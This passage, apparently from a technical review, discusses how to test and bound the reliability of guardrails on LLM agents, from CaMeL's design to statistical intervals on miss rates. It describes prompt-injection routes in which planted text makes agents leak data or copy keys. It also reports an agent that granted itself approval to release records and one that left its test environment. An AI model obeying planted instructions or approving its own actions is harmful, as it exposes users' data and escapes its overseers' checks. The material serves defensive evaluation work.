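They also list violations as 0% with the guardrails on, but they assumed this figure rather than measuring it. They used the guardrails to count violations in unprotected runs, then took the count to be zero once the same checks could block them, which is circular. The zero also covers only the checks they built. For the medical policy, they built 23 of the 34 checks they considered possible, and left out the other 11 mainly because they lacked the medical knowledge needed. The in-car benchmark's own policy score, which relies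 partly on a language model as judge, is somewhat more independent evidence, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

### Rules about combinations of tools

Checking each tool call separately can miss a danger that arises from several calls together. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to update a page on an outside website, but doing the second after the first can publish the records. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) handles such cases with logic rules. It describes each tool by a set of facts, such as whether it can run shell commands or reach the network, and adds facts about the user's task. A solver then derives everything that follows from the facts and the rules. One rule might deny any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The same facts always lead to the same verdict, and a reviewer can see which rule produced it.

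The facts come from the tool's description, a record of its requests to the operating system, trial runs and its source code. Each source has weaknesses. For example, a malicious developer can write a false description, and a trial run reveals only what the tool does during that run. Ravindran and Deochake also assume two of Anderson's conditions, that the enforcement program works correctly and that no tool can tamper with it.

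Their rules gave the right verdict in all 20 of their test scenarios for tool use, which they acknowledge were "co-designed with the policy rules". A conventional program and a language model with the full policy in its prompt also scored 20 out of 20, so the test gives no reason to prefer the logic rules on accuracy. A separate test of which tools to admit used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. With all four kinds of evidence, the rules rejected seven of the malicious tools and two of the harmless ones, and admitted the other six harmless ones only with restrictions.

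### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Rules about tools help less against prompt injection when the attacker's call closely resembles a legitimate one, such as a change to a standing payment. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, instead limits what planted text can influence. CaMeL divides the work between two language models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, but never reads untrusted content such as incoming emails. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or a summary. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

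Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a customer's complaint and email the summary to Dana, a colleague. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the complaint, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result to Dana. If the complaint contains an instruction to email someone else, the quarantined model may follow it and write a bad summary, but the program still sends only one email, to Dana. Planted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step. This guarantee does not depend on testing a sample of injections, because the model that writes the program never receives the planted text.

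Planted text can still change the values the program uses. For instance, if the program took the recipient's address from the complaint, an attacker could supply a different one. CaMeL therefore lets developers write a policy for each tool, which the interpreter applies just before calling it. For the property above, the policy would block an email if its content came from customer records and any recipient was outside the company. This part of the protection depends on how well developers write the policies.

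The design also rules out some legitimate work, because it cannot handle tasks whose steps appear only in the untrusted content (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). For example, it could not carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, because the privileged model would have to plan the steps without reading the list.

Because the plan is a program, it is possible to analyse it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert it into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every path through those states. A security team might require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network:

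Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

If any path isolates a computer without approval, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model can revise the plan before calling any tools. The researchers simplify loops, which may cause the checker to reject safe plans but should not hide violations. Their system can also use a language model to translate a policy from English into logic, but a translation mistake would make the system check the wrong property.

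### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's structure gives good reasons to trust it, but its developers did not prove that its tracking catches every flow of information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes flows that it misses. A program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. For example, if it changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable shows that the balance is not low. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so the unchanged variable keeps its "public" label.

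Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved that it has a property called noninterference. If two runs differ only in their secret data, everything an outside observer is allowed to see has the same probabilities in both, so the observer learns nothing about the secret. The theorem concerns probabilities because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It does not cover what someone could learn from whether a run finishes. A version for untrusted data limits what an attacker's text can influence. The theorem also covers code that the agent writes while it runs.

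The proof assistant Lean checked every step of the proof, and the interpreter that the theorem describes is the same program that calls the language model. An outsider with the code can rerun the check without relying on the researchers' reasoning, but they still have to judge whether noninterference is the property they need. When Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. These successes do not contradict the theorem, because it is about how labels spread, and people still choose the original labels, the exceptions and the policy for each tool.

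A guarantee that holds for one agent can also fail to protect a system of several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent calls others as tools. Each CaMeL agent treats the message from its caller as a trusted request. But the caller may have put text from an untrusted document into that message, and the second agent's privileged model then treats that text as an instruction. In their demonstration, the system sent private data to an outsider even though each agent kept to its own guarantee. They also proved that if agents can pass the output of one tool into a call to another, this weakness exists in every such system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data.

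As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues send untrusted values through a separate channel that the second agent's privileged model cannot read, and the interpreter enforces the separation. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts on each of five models. They ran these tests without any policies on data, so the results concern whether an attacker can add steps, not whether one can change a value within a permitted step.

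### The cost in completed tasks

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving every agent CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Completion falls partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, which stronger models seem to do better.

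Policies on data can further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks it completes. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without the checks. Tracking information therefore does not have to cause a large drop in completed tasks.

Hong and colleagues' rules had no such drawback, probably because they restated policies that the agent already had to follow, so many of the blocked actions would have been mistakes anyway, whereas CaMeL changes how the agent plans every task, including those with no attack and no risky action.

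### Correct rules, incomplete enforcement

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a barrier with sound rules can still fail. The paper's simulated agent plans military medical evacuations. Its barrier has rules about where aircraft and patient records may go, what must have happened before a tool call, and what a text contains. The barrier tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the rules permit the result.

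To check the rules about timing, the researchers also ran them in MonPoly, an established monitoring program that they had not written. Across 18 scenarios, their barrier and MonPoly reported violations at the same 6 of 32 points in time. This agreement is good evidence that the barrier implements those rules, but it isn't a proof, because it covers only particular cases. The other two kinds of rules had no such independent check. In 400 further generated scenarios, the barrier missed no attacks and blocked no legitimate runs.

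After the main evaluation, Kekatos and colleagues looked for ways around the enforcement and found two defects. Three tools could create, copy or summarise a patient record in a forbidden place without going through the location check. The agent could also grant itself the authority it needed to release a record, because the checker accepted approvals with no record of who had issued them. More work on the logic of the rules would not have revealed either defect.

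The three unchecked tools were found in three different ways, one of them when the agent happened to do things in an unusual order during a live run. The researchers then wrote a test that uses every tool able to place a record to try to place one somewhere forbidden, and passes only if every attempt is refused. They also made the barrier ignore approvals that the agent had issued to itself, and reran the whole evaluation. They do not claim that their search was exhaustive.

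Their hand-written scenarios also missed an inconsistency in the code that made the barrier refuse a legitimate release of records even when the agent had the right approval. The hand-written attack that used this route included no approval, so the block looked correct. The generator produced 33 legitimate cases with an approval, and the barrier refused them all until the researchers fixed the code. They had designed the attacks against their own rules, and they warn that a suite designed against a specification "will flatter it". The warning also applies to the generated scenarios, because these vary the details of seven families that the same people devised.

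In another set of 400 missions, the barrier also reduced the completion rate from 100% to 85%. In all 60 missions that the agent abandoned, it could not reach any permitted destination. Judging the barrier by completed tasks would count these missions against it, although the agent could have finished them only by breaking the rules.

### How far a proof can replace testing

Structural guarantees, such as the check on flown flights and the separation between CaMeL's two models, work even against requests that nobody has thought of yet. Testing with a set of attacks cannot provide that assurance. An outside reviewer can also read a rule and judge whether it is the right one, which is impossible with the weights of a guard model.

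Ravindran and Deochake favour logic rules but caution that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A barrier with a wrong rule will make the same mistake every time. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *ADMITBench*, a framework for checking actions that language models recommend in industrial plants. Anyone can replay its verdicts and get the same result, but the verdicts depend on a description of the plant that people wrote and other people need to review.

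A proof that a checker blocks every labelled message to an outside address is better evidence than any number of test cases. But showing that customer data cannot leave the company also requires a complete list of routes and correct labels. Several of the failures in these studies were gaps of this kind, including the unchecked tools, the self-issued approval and the agent that trusted its caller's message. The developers' own tests mostly used fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence that no other gaps remain. Someone other than the person who wrote the list of routes has to check it for missing tools.

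## How can a test be built independently of the barrier?

To find what a barrier's developers overlooked, a tester has to get the hazards, test cases and verdicts from sources other than the barrier. Each needs its own precaution, because a test that gets one of them independently can still rely on the barrier for another.

### Hazards and case writers

The tester starts by listing what the agent could damage. For a coding agent, the list might include the project's history, stored passwords, customer records and backups. An agent can delete, alter or disclose each of these through a mistake, overeagerness or a planted instruction. Four assets, three kinds of harm and three causes give 36 combinations, which the tester can write down without reading the barrier's rules. Some will be too unlikely to test, but others can see which ones the tester leaves out and question that decision.

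Incident reports add hazards that few people would think of, such as the agent that followed links out of a test environment into live files. The tester also needs a list of the routes by which an action can reach each asset. *guardscope* (2026), a tool that measures which actions a barrier checks, separates ordinary tool calls from actions that an agent passes to another agent, a background process or a scheduled job.

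The people who write the cases should receive these lists, the agent's tools and the specification, but not the barrier's rules. A writer who knows that a rule blocks "rm" will tend to write cases around that rule, either by using "rm" or by avoiding it. Writers will probably find questions the specification doesn't answer, such as whether an agent may delete a colleague's files. The system's owner should settle these questions before anyone runs the barrier, because afterwards it is tempting to settle them in the barrier's favour.

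Published tests are often only partly independent of the barrier. An academic team wrote *HarnessSecurity-Bench* to test products that other organisations had built, so it is independent of the developers. But the four engineers who designed its 23 tasks had also helped to classify the products' security mechanisms, and they organised the tasks around those mechanisms. To test command allowlists, for example, they planted documents that presented programs outside the list as required tools. Such tasks are useful for checking whether an existing mechanism works, but much less useful for discovering that a product needs a mechanism nobody has built.

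Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a guard model on cases from 698 scenarios and tested it on cases from 254 others, so the guard could not pass by memorizing the training cases. However, both sets came from the same generator and the same ten kinds of policy, so any kind of violation the generator doesn't produce is missing from both.

### A legitimate twin for each dangerous case

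Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes to delete a folder called "archive". In the dangerous case, the folder holds the only copy of the customer backups. In its legitimate twin, the request, command and folder name are the same, but the folder holds files that also exist elsewhere. A barrier that treats both deletions the same way will either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. To tell them apart, it has to find out what the folder contains.

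The twins should differ only in the fact that matters, because otherwise a barrier can pass by recognising a superficial difference. In Shang and colleagues' test set, every violation uses a tool that the policy permits. If the policy caps transfers at $500, for example, the barrier has to check the amount, because blocking all transfers would also block the legitimate ones.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* combines a legitimate task and an attack in the same run. Its designers added attacks to the files, documentation and services the agent would encounter, but kept the user's request and at least one safe way to complete it unchanged. The test can therefore show when a product stops attacks only by failing to do the task. When the testers marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, refused to start in all 40 runs. Attack success fell from 73.3% to zero, the best result of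 any product in that comparison, but utility also fell from 100% to zero.

### The final state as the oracle

After each run, the tester examines the machine. In the disk-space example, the oracle checks whether the backups still exist with the same contents and whether the agent freed any space. Neither the barrier's report that it blocked a deletion nor the agent's statement that it finished the job counts as evidence.

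Comparing the machine before and after a test can miss some hazards, because copying a secret to an outside server can leave the machine unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore also placed a unique dummy secret in the agent's environment and checked whether it arrived at a server standing in for the attacker's. They kept the checks and verdicts outside the agent's workspace so that the agent could not read or alter them.

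A second record can also show which actions never reached the barrier. *guardscope* compares the actions a barrier evaluated with those the operating system's kernel recorded. If an action appears only in the kernel's record, the agent used a route that the barrier does not cover.

### Running with the barrier on and off

If the backups survive, the agent may never have tried to delete them, so the tester also runs the same case with the barrier off. If the agent deletes the backups in most runs without the barrier and in none with it, the barrier probably prevented the deletions. Everything else has to stay the same, and each setting needs several runs because agents behave differently between runs.

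The testing equipment can also change the agent's behaviour. In the customer-service study described earlier, Im tested three "gates" that check the agent's actions before it changes the database. Im first compared the benchmark's original agent with one that had the gates installed but switched off. Both averaged 0.36 on the 50 airline tasks, so any later difference was more likely to come from the gates.

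Before Zhu and colleagues could switch any mechanisms on or off, they had to find out which products had them. Two researchers and three language models separately rated all 400 pairings of 40 products and ten mechanisms, using documentation and, where available, source code. At least three of the five raters agreed on 382 pairings, and the two researchers settled the other 18 with a third researcher. The team confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 pairings, found it absent in 83, and could not resolve 112. It could not resolve 53% of the pairings for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones, so outsiders often cannot establish whether a closed-source product has a particular barrier.

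The team then ran the 23 tasks on six products, with ten runs for each combination of task, product and setting, for a total of 2,500 runs. The table shows averages for the products whose mechanism the testers could switch. As before, the percentages are of individual checks.

| Mechanism | Tasks | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 2 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
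| Network isolation | 2 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 2 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 2 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 2 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 3 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Project trust setting | 4 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
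| Filter for planted instructions (one product) | 2 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Agents are less protected when automatic approval is on, because it removes a barrier. When it was off, a language model answered the permission requests in place of a user. The 29.2% figure therefore depends on that model's judgment. Claude Code's users accept 93% of prompts, and people who approve that many might stop far fewer attacks. The figure also varied by product, from 0% in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex.

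In one of the network isolation tasks, the attack and the legitimate work needed the same connection. The agent had to download and install software packages, and the installation secretly sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the theft and the installation, because the agent could not download the packages.

Read-only mode reduced utility the most, by 34 percentage points, but 347 of the 367 checks it lost required the agent to save changes, which the mode prevents. A user who only wanted an analysis would lose much less. The benefit is also hard to judge, because attacks succeeded so rarely without the mode that it could have lowered their success rate by at most 8.3 points.

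A barrier can also improve utility. Without the denylist, some agents followed a planted instruction to copy a signing key into a report, which spoiled the report. Blocking the copy stopped the attack and kept the report usable.

The averages hide large differences between products. Limits on file paths reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Anyone choosing between the two needs these separate figures, because the average of 46.9% is far from both.

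All the runs used the same underlying model, GLM-5.2. This makes the products easier to compare, but every figure depends on how readily that model follows planted instructions. The barriers would have less to prevent with a more resistant model, and a more resourceful one might find more ways around them. The network isolation result should apply to other models because isolation does not depend on the agent's choices. The allowlist result is less likely to apply, since some attacks succeeded only because the agent tried another command after a refusal. The runs also took place in isolated containers with simulated services, and each row of the table is based on two to four tasks, regardless of how many times the team repeated them.

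On/off comparisons can also show that a barrier does not help. Im's agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of episodes without the gates, and turning on all three did not significantly reduce that rate. In the retail tasks with GPT-4.1, the gates turned 17 correct outcomes into failures and only 4 failures into correct outcomes, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A possible cause, based on the records of two episodes, is that the gates' checker received a shortened version of the conversation. It left out an order's status in one case and the customer's login in the other, so the checker rejected valid requests.

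### Freezing the test before the first run

A tester who has seen the results can change them by dropping a case that seems unfair, moving a threshold or repairing a check. Each change may be justified, but testers are more likely to look for mistakes in results they dislike. They should therefore decide on the cases, labels, pass criterion, number of runs and analysis before the first run, and publish a dated copy of this plan or its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone alters it.

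*SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan experiments, used software to block its formal run unless all 167 locked files matched their hashes. Its developers also locked the analysis code before any formal score existed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that agents do, ruled that a held-out model would no longer count as held out if anyone fixed the test program after that model had run.

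A test's independence also depends on what the testers knew when they froze it. For *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), researchers selected 64 agent actions before running any guard on edited versions of them. They warn that "frozen" does not mean preregistered, because they had already seen the labels and some guards' earlier verdicts. That knowledge could have influenced which actions they selected.

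### Borrowed verdicts

A tester can use cases that somebody else has already judged instead of labeling new ones. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, did this for a prototype that decides which of an agent's possible plans comply with policy. The cases came from Gatekeeper, a public library of rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The library includes 180 sample configurations, each with a published verdict on whether the rules should admit it. Chernov translated 28 of the 49 policies into Brain API's rule language, which could not express the rest, and compared the prototype's verdicts with the published ones.

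The first run matched 37 of 42 verdicts, or 88%. All five disagreements involved exemptions. Gatekeeper can excuse one program in a configuration while still checking the others, but Chernov's rule language could not express this. After Chernov extended the language, the prototype matched all 42 verdicts, 19 to admit and 23 to refuse. The first run's 88% is the better estimate of agreement on new cases because it predates the repair. The five disagreements were the most useful result because they exposed a defect that Chernov says was "invisible to inspection".

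A set of verdicts can be independent of one barrier but not of another. Gatekeeper's developers publish these verdicts to test their own rules, so testing Gatekeeper on the same cases would be nearly circular.

Chernov also tried Cedar, a language for access rules whose published examples have no verdicts. For one example, Cedar's reference program supplied the answers to 81 requests, and Brain API agreed on 78. That figure is inflated because 71 of the answers were refusals, which a system that refuses by default gets right automatically. Of the 10 requests that Cedar allowed, Brain API allowed 7. Trying to translate the rules had already exposed a more serious problem. Brain API originally allowed anything that no rule prohibited, whereas Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits.

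Outside references also have errors. If Cedar's program wrongly allows a request, a barrier that correctly refuses it is marked wrong. A reference can also be correct but measure the wrong thing. Gatekeeper's verdicts show whether Brain API applies those rules correctly, but not whether the rules would stop an agent from doing harm. Chernov wrote the translations, so the test would reveal a mistake in one only if a case depended on it.

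### Planting faults in the barrier

Even a well-built test might miss a fault in the barrier. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults by planting known ones. The tester makes a copy of the barrier, called a mutant, that contains one small fault, runs the whole set of tests on it, and repeats the process with other faults.

Suppose a tester makes 20 faulty copies of a barrier that stops customer data from leaving the company by email. One ignores BCC recipients, another treats an outside domain as internal, and a third approves any message when it cannot read the data's label. At least one test fails for 11 of the 20 copies, so the mutation score is 11/20, or 55%.

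The tester then examines the nine survivors. Some changes have no effect on behaviour, such as swapping the order of two checks when a message must pass both. If three of the nine are like this, no test could have detected them, so they are excluded and the score becomes 11/17, or 65%. Each of the other six points to a missing test. For example, if the version that ignores blind-copy recipients survived, the tests contain no message that sends customer data to an outsider by blind copy.

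The 55% is the share of planted faults that the tests found. It does not mean that the barrier stops 55% of dangerous actions, since the original barrier may have none of these faults. The tests could also find a different share of real faults, which may be quite different from the planted ones.

A circular test can even get a perfect mutation score. In the earlier example of a barrier whose rules cover 12 of 20 hazard types, the developer wrote 25 cases for each rule. Deleting any rule would make its 25 cases fail, so the tests would detect all 12 deletions. The barrier would still miss 30% of dangerous actions because it has no rules for the other 8 hazard types, and deleting existing rules cannot reveal that gap. Mutation testing therefore cannot replace the independent list of hazards.

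The score also depends heavily on who chooses the faults. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes tests of Oathpost, Shaw's own barrier, which can intercept a tool call in four places and sends each call to the same policy checker. When Shaw planted faults from the test suite's own catalogue, the tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault that could make a difference. Shaw then made small changes throughout the source code. The tests missed 73 of 149 changes in the code that passes calls to the checker, and 86 of 343 in the checker itself. Some of the missed changes were probably harmless, but the tests were clearly less thorough than one would expect from the perfect score.

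The hand-written cases also missed a real defect. At one of the four places, Oathpost failed to consult the policy if a call contained an extremely large whole number. Shaw found this only after adding 1,360 automatically generated cases.

In 217 cases, Shaw planted a fault that made Oathpost drop a call's arguments before the policy check. The verdict stayed the same in 97 of them because the policy did not depend on the missing arguments. The tests caught these 97 only because they compared the request that reached the checker with the original call, as well as checking the verdict. If the tests had missed it, the fault could have let a dangerous action through as soon as somebody added a rule that used those arguments.

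Oathpost checks each call with two separately written programs and gives no decision if they disagree. This exposed 228 of the 343 mutants in the checker. But the two programs share some code, and when a fault there changes both verdicts in the same way, they still agree. Five such faults were caught only by comparison with verdicts that a person had written in advance. The same weakness affects any oracle that compares two implementations with a common source.

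Planting faults can also show how many tests cover each part of a barrier, which may be few even when the total is large. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes a control layer for agents whose original code passed all 43 tests. Switching off five protections one at a time made 2, 15, 4, 3 and 2 tests fail. The tests covered all five protections, but two of them were covered by only two tests each. According to the paper, five faults are too few to show that the tests are adequate.

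In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in ten systems of cooperating agents. Three sets of tests, meant to resemble ordinary practice, detected between 40% and 56% of the faults that let an agent make a forbidden tool call. Ordinary tests give the agent legitimate tasks, so they reveal a missing restriction only if the agent happens to try the forbidden tool. A fourth set, with a test for each restriction, detected every fault, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers counted only faults that such tests could reveal. The three ordinary sets were simple imitations that followed fixed selection rules, so real developers' tests may do better or worse.

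A test that involves an agent can fail by chance, so the tester has to decide what counts as detecting a fault. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and required at least two runs to differ from the normal behaviour. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) used a threshold chosen before the experiments. The share of passed tests had to fall by more than 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

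### When oracles disagree

Every step so far assumes that someone can say what the right outcome was. To compare several oracles, Im and a colleague separately labeled 120 of the customer-service episodes without seeing any automated verdict. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of episodes, but on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%. After discussing the criterion and judging policy again, they agreed on 74%, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.31. They then settled the remaining disagreements together. Outside annotators might have disagreed more.

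The table compares five oracles with the final human labels. The first column of figures shows how many episodes the oracle passed despite a forbidden database change, and the second shows how many it failed even though the annotators found nothing wrong.

| Oracle | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
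| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule that checks whether a change was expected | 0 | 2 |
| Comparison with the correct final state | 0 | 9 |

A stronger judge missed fewer forbidden changes. When it was also given the policy, it missed none but rejected most of the correct episodes. Repeating the judgment would not have revealed these problems. In the main experiment, the GPT-4.1-mini judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of episodes, yet it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed the final-state comparison.

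The simple rule looks best in the table, but it caught only 24 of the 53 episodes in which the annotators found that the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task required a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. A state-based oracle for a rent payment therefore has to check the account and the amount, as well as whether a payment changed.

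Labels can also be wrong because an agent does something the case's author did not expect. For *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) wrote 60 dangerous and 60 safe cases in which the agent cannot see the fact that decides whether an action is allowed. In one, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and the folder contains a document that only HR and managers may see. Five models worked through all 120 cases, and people then reviewed the 600 records. The reviewers changed 32 labels (5.3%) because the agent had avoided the violation in 14 runs of dangerous cases and had committed one in 18 runs of safe cases.

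These corrections made Wu and Gong's own barrier, Sentinel, look worse. It missed 37 violations under the corrected labels, including 13 in cases designed to be safe. The original labels would have counted those 13 as correct approvals. Testers should therefore label each run by what the agent did, even if they wrote the case themselves.

Removing doubtful cases makes the labels more reliable but the test less realistic. A blind review of 100 of Shang and colleagues' test episodes confirmed 98% of their labels. But the researchers had already discarded every case in which their rule checker gave no definite answer or a human reviewer rejected the label. A barrier in use has to handle such cases too, so testers should report how many they removed.

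## What do a few hundred passing cases establish?

Suppose an independent tester sends 300 dangerous actions to a barrier, and the barrier blocks them all. The measured miss rate is zero, but a barrier that lets through one dangerous action in 200 on average would also block all 300 in 22% of such tests. A clean result therefore rules out high miss rates but not low ones, and the more cases the barrier passes, the lower the miss rates that can be ruled out.

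### The bound when nothing fails

Let *p* be the true miss rate, so that the barrier blocks a randomly picked dangerous action with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, it blocks *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually rule out any miss rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

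(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 300 cases, this gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. When *p* is small, it is about 3/*n*. This follows from taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*.

| Dangerous cases, all blocked | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Shortcut 3/*n* |
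|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 dangerous cases without a miss to support a claim that a barrier misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous actions. Harmless cases don't count towards this bound, so if they make up half of a 300-case suite, the bound on the miss rate is 2.0%.

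Doctors know the shortcut as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so an operation with a small series isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with a large series. Likewise, a barrier that has passed 100 cases isn't necessarily worse than one that has passed 300.

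### The chance of at least one miss

A barrier with a low miss rate can still lead to harm if it faces enough dangerous attempts. If *p* is the miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A barrier that has passed 300 cases may still have a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in 200 dangerous attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

| Miss rate | 20 dangerous attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
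|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

How soon a user reaches 200 dangerous attempts depends on how often the agent proposes them. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, reaching 200 takes about 200,000 actions. One developer may never run that many, but a company with thousands of agents will.

By the same arithmetic, weak defences differ little in how likely they are to be breached after a few attempts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested how often a small language model obeyed instructions planted in a text it had to summarise. The most effective kind of instruction worked about half the time. The paper puts the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at 99.8%, or 99.5% when the model's prompt included a warning.

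### Intervals for suites with some misses

If the barrier misses 3 of 300 cases, the observed miss rate is 1%, and the tester needs a range around it. Most people learn the normal approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements roughly follow a bell curve. With *p̂* as the observed rate, the 95% interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

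When a test finds no misses, *p̂* and the margin of error are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the barrier perfect. Three other methods avoid this problem.

The Wilson interval works backwards from each possible true rate. It calculates how much results would vary if that rate were correct, and keeps the rate if the observed one is within 1.96 standard errors of it. Because it takes the variation from the possible true rate, the margin doesn't vanish when the observed rate is zero. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

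(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. For 3 misses in 300 cases, it includes every miss rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of three or fewer misses and at least a 2.5% chance of three or more. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but are often wider than necessary.

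A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of the tester's beliefs about the miss rate before the test. If the tester considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, their belief after *x* misses in *n* cases follows a Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Only this method lets the tester say there is a 95% probability that the miss rate lies in the range. The other methods describe how often, over many tests, the procedure gives a range that contains the true miss rate.

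| Method (95%, two-sided) | 3 misses in 300 | 0 misses in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| Wilson | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0.0% to 1.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.4% to 2.9% | 0.0% to 1.2% |

The last three methods agree closely on the upper limit, which matters most for a barrier. Their upper limits for a clean run are slightly above the 1.0% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three allows all 5% at the upper end. Comparing published bounds therefore requires checking whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

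Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates to measure how often each method's interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in small tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

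The simulations probably understate the problem for barriers, because the normal approximation works best far from 0% and 100%, where most of the simulated success rates were. If a barrier's true miss rate is 1% and the suite has 300 cases, the normal interval contains 1% in only about 80% of tests. In most of the others, the barrier misses one case or none, and the interval ends below 1%, which makes the barrier look better than it is. The Wilson interval contains the true rate in about 97% of these tests.

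### Repeated and similar cases

Testers often reach 300 results by running 60 scenarios five times each. If the barrier handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the other four runs add less than four new scenarios would. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. With *n* runs in total and *m* runs per scenario, the number of independent cases that would give as much information is

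*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

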